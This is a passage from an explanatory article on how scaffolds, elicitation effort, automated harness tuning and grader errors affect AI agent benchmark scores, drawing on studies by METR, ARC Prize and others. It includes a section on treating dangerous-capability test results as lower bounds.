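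OpenAI goes further than Epoch AI and recommends its product settings for comparing models as well, arguing that they best match real-world use. This makes sense for deciding which company's service to buy, since customers get the model and the memory features together, but not for deciding which model is better under equal conditions. OpenAI also has an interest in this recommendation, because its models score much higher with those settings. Even so, ARC Prize's later results largely confirmed OpenAI's diagnosis.

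Because a product can change while keeping its name, the tester also has to record the version and, if possible, keep a copy.

### Best-effort elicitation

Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and a scaffold that bring out what a model can do. It matters most when the question is whether a model has a dangerous capability. An attacker will choose whatever scaffold works, so the relevant quantity is the model's best score across all the scaffolds *S* and budgets *B* that someone could realistically use:

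capability(M) = the highest value of score(M, S, E, G, B) over all feasible S and B

No tester can try every scaffold, so any measured score is a lower bound on what the model would score with the best one. This assumes that the grader is correct, the agent didn't find the answers online, and luck didn't inflate the score. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with that scaffold and budget on that attempt.

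If an agent fails all 20 of its attempts to break into a test server, the evaluator still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate of nearly 14% per attempt. At a true rate of 13.9%, 20 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, because 0.861²⁰ is about 0.05. An attacker with that success rate and ten attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Running more attempts would narrow the uncertainty for the scaffold in the test, but wouldn't show what the model could do in a better one.

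Past gaps give some idea of how far a better scaffold could raise the score. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If a safety policy requires extra protections once a model passes half the tasks in a hacking test, and a model scores 33%, an equally large gap would put it well above the threshold. The evaluator therefore needs a wide safety margin, but nobody knows exactly how wide, because the largest gap found so far may not be the largest possible.

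Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports an even larger gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the official results. The two figures may not be comparable, because ARC Prize uses a restricted set of games for its official tests and Strands probably ran the public ones. But if even half of the gap is real, the official score was far below what Opus 5 could do.

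METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents can work on their own, treats its published estimates as lower bounds for this reason. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of task length, and less on the others. That is a lot of work for a test covering many models, but a determined criminal group or a government could do far more. The unequal effort also makes the models harder to compare, since those with better-tuned scaffolds have an advantage.

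Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute have the same problem. The institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, which Starace used for the GAIA experiment. Shared tools like Inspect save evaluators from building everything from scratch, but someone still has to adapt the scaffold to each model and task.

Best-effort testing can't prove that a model lacks a capability, because another prompt might have worked. But evaluators can make a failure more convincing by matching the effort that a plausible attacker would make. They can also check whether the score was still rising when they stopped, and read the logs of failed runs. If most of those runs ended in malformed commands or lost notes, a better scaffold would probably help. If the agent had everything it needed and never thought of a workable attack, a better scaffold is less likely to be enough.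 Zhang and colleagues cite APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, where most failures came from execution and orchestration rather than missing knowledge, so failures that a scaffold might fix seem to be common.

A simpler scaffold sometimes elicits better performance from a model. In one case that Zhang and colleagues collected, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

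Scaffolds may matter less for how safely a model behaves than for what it can do. Starace cites a large controlled study of six leading models in which scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmarks when the evaluation format stayed the same. That is reassuring for tests of behavior such as refusals or honesty, but it doesn't help rule out a capability.

### Letting software tune the scaffold

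Weeks of engineering per model are expensive, so researchers have started to automate the work. Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) both improve a scaffold while leaving the model alone. In outline, this kind of search works as follows:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and the software saves the logs and scores.
2. A model proposes a change to the scaffold's code, prompts or tools.
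3. The agent attempts tasks again in the revised scaffold.
4. The search keeps changes that raise the score and starts another round.

Zhang and colleagues report that AHE raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. In Zheng and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, Meta-Harness scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the scaffold it started from.

Part of any such gain can be luck. If a search tries 20 equally good variants, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will be about 3.7 points above the variants' true level on average. That is about half of AHE's 7.3-point gain, although the actual number of variants and amount of chance variation could be quite different.

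The search can also produce gains that are repeatable but specific to the benchmark's tasks. If a scaffold's new instructions mention a file format that appears in three of the tasks, the score will be higher on every run, but the agent will be no better at anything else. The original Meta-Harness work ran this risk by tuning and testing on the same tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, AHE's changes also helped models from other developers, so they probably aren't specific to GPT-5.4. They could still be specific to the benchmark, because a hint about its tasks would help every model.

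The remedy is to run the search on one set of tasks and report the score on another set that the search did not use. ARC Prize does something similar with the open-source systems it verifies. It accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if the results on the public and restricted games are within 15 points of each other. This check is fairly loose because the public games are harder. An untuned system should score lower on them, so a system that scores the same on both sets may already be fitted to the public games.

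Automatic tuning could make best-effort comparisons fairer than they are now, provided the final score comes from separate tasks. A tester could give each model the same number of tuning rounds, instead of spending three weeks of an engineer's time on one and an afternoon on another. Automatic tuning is also useful in tests of dangerous capabilities, because if a search can find a better scaffold cheaply, attackers can run one too.

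### A grid, and what to disclose

The fourth option is to run every model in every scaffold. Only this design shows how much a comparison depends on the scaffold, including whether any models change rank. Zhang and colleagues call it a factorial protocol and want testers to publish a breakdown of variance and the number of reversals, as they did for their own experiment.

The main drawback of testing every model in several scaffolds is cost. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two scaffolds, and the 12 runs cost about $360,000. At the same average price, testing five models in four scaffolds at a single effort level would cost about $600,000. Someone also has to judge which scaffolds to use, and a different four could give a different average.

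Testers can reduce the cost by using a grid only for models whose scores are close, since the scaffold is most likely to determine their ranking. They can also publish the result for every model-scaffold pair, so that readers who use one of the scaffolds can look at its results instead of the average.

Whichever design a tester chooses, readers need to know what it was. Zhang and colleagues argue for disclosure rather than a single scaffold for the whole field. A short card attached to each score would do most of the work. ARC Prize's published information is enough to fill one in for GPT-6 Astra's two best scores:

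| Item | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do models compare with the same minimal interface? | How well does the model do with its provider's memory features? |
| Memory | Notes the model chooses to keep | Private reasoning, plus compaction |
| Extra tools | None by default | None by default |
| Tasks | Restricted games | Restricted games |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High (best of six levels) |
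| Number of runs | One | One |
| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both scores on the day GPT-6 Astra launched. A card is useful only if it appears with the score, and the opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement gave 99.9% without mentioning the scaffold.

The card should also include the run budget, because the official rules may not show what a tester spent. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but every one of the 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that.

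Even a complete card can't fully describe the provider adapter, because ARC Prize can't see the model's private reasoning and OpenAI could change how its service stores or summarises it. ARC Prize does publish its test code, the model settings and a replay of every game, so outsiders can at least check what the agent did.

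## What a pass or a fail says about real work

Even a fully disclosed score can be wrong, because a grader may reject good work (a false fail) or accept bad work (a false pass). Let *t* be the share of tasks an agent really does correctly, *r* the share of good work the grader rejects, and *a* the share of bad work it accepts. Then:

measured pass rate = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of good work and accepts 10% of bad work. On 100 tasks, three agents would score as follows:

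| Tasks done correctly | False fails | False passes | Measured passes | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 26 | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| 60 | 6 | 4 | 58 | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 82 | 9 of 18 (50%) |

The errors raise the weakest agent's score and lower the strongest one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56. The last column also varies widely, even though the grader is the same in every row, because a strong agent has few real failures and false fails make up a larger share of its recorded fails.

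### Good work marked as failed

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how often a recorded failure is wrong. The audit covers 150 public runs scored as zero, taken from five benchmarks. The runs were drawn at random within each benchmark and spread across different agents.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run from its logs and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs (the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed) without seeing the models' labels. When the two groups disagreed, a majority vote decided the label.

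| Benchmark | Failed runs | Good work rejected | Task broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business records and forms) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

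In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the run as a failure. In one OSWorld task, the agent was asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The 95% interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. It is much wider for single benchmarks, roughly 10% to 42% for WebArena and 10% to 29% for OSWorld, so the audit doesn't show which of the two has the better grader. The labels also depend partly on judgment. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% for one AI model to 20% for one human group.

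The 15.3% is a share of failures, so adding 15 points to a score would be a mistake. If 8 in 57 of an agent's OSWorld failures were good work, a score of 80% would rise by about three points and a score of 30% by about ten. The true share probably also differs between agents, as in the example above.

Like the audit of WebArena-Lite, this one can't estimate false passes, because Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that had failed.

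Of the 122 runs that had really failed, 36 did so mainly because the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A scaffold that detects loops might have prevented some of these failures.

### Passing the tests and passing review

An agent can also pass a task it hasn't done. Less obviously, its work can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use.

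METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this problem on SWE-bench Verified. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models on 95 tasks, and all but 31 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written each patch.

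They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points above their raw merge rates and 24.2 points above the adjusted rates. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but wrote a mergeable patch on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore merge about 39% of the AI patches that pass the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

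Not all of these rejections mean the grader was wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. If a badly written patch fixes the bug, passing it is a mistake only if a pass is supposed to mean that the project can use the patch.

METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and eight minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most tasks in Verified are short.

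The study has limits that work in both directions:

- The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.
- The maintainers ignored missing tests, which real projects often require. This made the review easier for the AI patches.
- The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, since their projects had already merged them.
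- The adjusted gap varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, and the study covered only three of Verified's 12 projects.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models may write cleaner patches, so subtracting 24 points from Claude Opus 5's 97.0% would not give a reliable estimate of its merge rate. The evidence that merge rates rise more slowly than test scores is also weak, because the difference depends on which models METR includes.

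The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one of those tasks. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's audit of Verified would suggest, but METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### Copies of websites and live ones

Live websites are more realistic than WebArena's copies, but tasks on them aren't always harder. OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, than on WebArena Verified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested the same model on other live sites, where it did far worse:

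| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.4's score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Mostly finding things on live sites | 92.8% | OpenAI |
| WebArena Verified | Finding and changing things on copies of sites | 67.3% | OpenAI |
| ClawBench | Purchases, bookings and applications on live sites | 6.5% | ClawBench's developers |

In ClawBench, the agent fills in real forms on 144 sites, and the test software blocks the final request so that no order or application goes through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the 153 tasks.

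GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%, mostly because it quit early. It stopped before the time limit in 85 of its 153 runs and averaged only 13 tool calls per task. Human graders passed 8.5% of the same runs, so grading errors explain little of the low score. But all the models ran in the OpenClaw scaffold, and another scaffold might have kept GPT-5.4 working longer. A run could also fail because the website blocked the agent. The user still doesn't get the booking, but the failure is weak evidence that the model couldn't have filled in the form.

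### Who grades a live website

Because live sites keep changing, testers usually rely on people or language models to grade the runs. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* recommends an automatic judge called WebJudge, which agrees with people 85.7% of the time.

The grading method can change which model ranks higher. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists two Claude models that Yutori tested under the same settings. People passed 61.0% of Claude 4.0's runs and 55.0% of Claude 4.5's, while WebJudge passed 47.7% and 59.3%.

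The highest score on the tracker, 97.0%, belongs to a product from Browser Use, which graded the runs with its own judge. OpenAI used a different judge for GPT-5.4's 92.8% and hasn't published the runs. The best score on Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. Princeton has stopped adding models, and the newest one listed dates from August 2025. Models have improved since then, but the scaffolds and judges also differ, so the 50-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 doesn't measure that improvement.

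*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two graders with human judgments of 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge passed 40% of the runs that people considered failures and rejected 12% of those they considered successes. The researchers' own grader passed only 8% of the failures but rejected 31% of the successes.

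They then used both graders on a GPT-5 agent. WebJudge gave it 62.0% and the new grader gave it 48.6%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

*t* = (measured pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

Correcting the scores with the error rates from Fara-7B gives 46% for WebJudge and 67% for the new grader. The two estimates should agree, since they describe nearly the same runs. Either the graders make different errors on GPT-5's work than on Fara-7B's, or 106 runs were too few to measure the error rates well. Either way, a correction from one agent isn't safe to use on another.

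### Changing tasks on live websites

Live benchmarks also lose tasks as sites change or block automated visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) left out 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because nine sites blocked the network used in its experiments. *FocusMem* (2026) left out 34.

Leaving out tasks can change an agent's score a lot or hardly at all. In *Back to Basics*, doing so raised one agent's score on Online-Mind2Web only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Dropping 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, an older live benchmark, raised the same agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%.

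*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) found that companies reporting WebVoyager scores had dropped or changed different tasks. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

The revised set has 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets any dates relative to the day of the test. People grade the runs and may help the agent past a CAPTCHA. Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent, scored 68.6% on this version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

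The revised test is harder, so the 18-point drop doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. About 15% of the original tasks asked for well-known facts or answers that a simple search would find, and the researchers replaced such tasks with more demanding ones. An agent that finds the answer on a different website now fails. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, also makes a competing web agent. Still, the audit is good evidence that WebVoyager scores from different companies aren't comparable.

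The newest results on live sites come from companies with products to sell. Browser Use's *Claude Fable browser agent benchmark* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks, 12 more than GPT-5.5, at about $5.81 per task. Four of Fable's 20 failures came from a 30-minute time limit.

### What the human scores mean

OpenAI described GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The human figure comes from the original 2024 OSWorld study, which tested computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. WebArena's human score also comes from computer science students.

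An agent that scores above 72% therefore passes more of these tasks than students who are new to the software, but it may not match someone who uses the software for a living. An accountant who works in spreadsheets every day would probably pass more of the spreadsheet tasks than the students did, and finish them faster.

The comparison with the students isn't quite fair either, because they attempted the original tasks while GPT-5.4 attempted XLANG Lab's repaired version. The students might well have scored above 72% on the repaired tasks.

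A human score below 100% doesn't always reflect a lack of skill. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of patches by experienced programmers that the projects had already accepted. If reviewers disagree that often about professional work, a perfect score may be impossible, and a model can match the human score without being as good as the people who set it.

The tasks are also short. The students took a median of two minutes on each, while an office job involves keeping track of many such tasks over hours or days. OSWorld 2.0 uses longer workflows, and the best listed agent completes only 42% of them.

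GDPval, another benchmark in OpenAI's announcement, has a more demanding human baseline. It compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, on products such as sales presentations and accounting spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. This result is much better evidence about skilled work than the OSWorld score, but the tasks are clearly specified, so they don't test whether a model can find out what a client wants.

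An agent can also be very reliable at one narrow job. OpenAI's announcement quotes a customer that tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts every time. A customer's praise in a product launch is weak evidence, and these sites are probably much alike. But a company with a similar job would learn more from running a test like this on its own work than from any public score.
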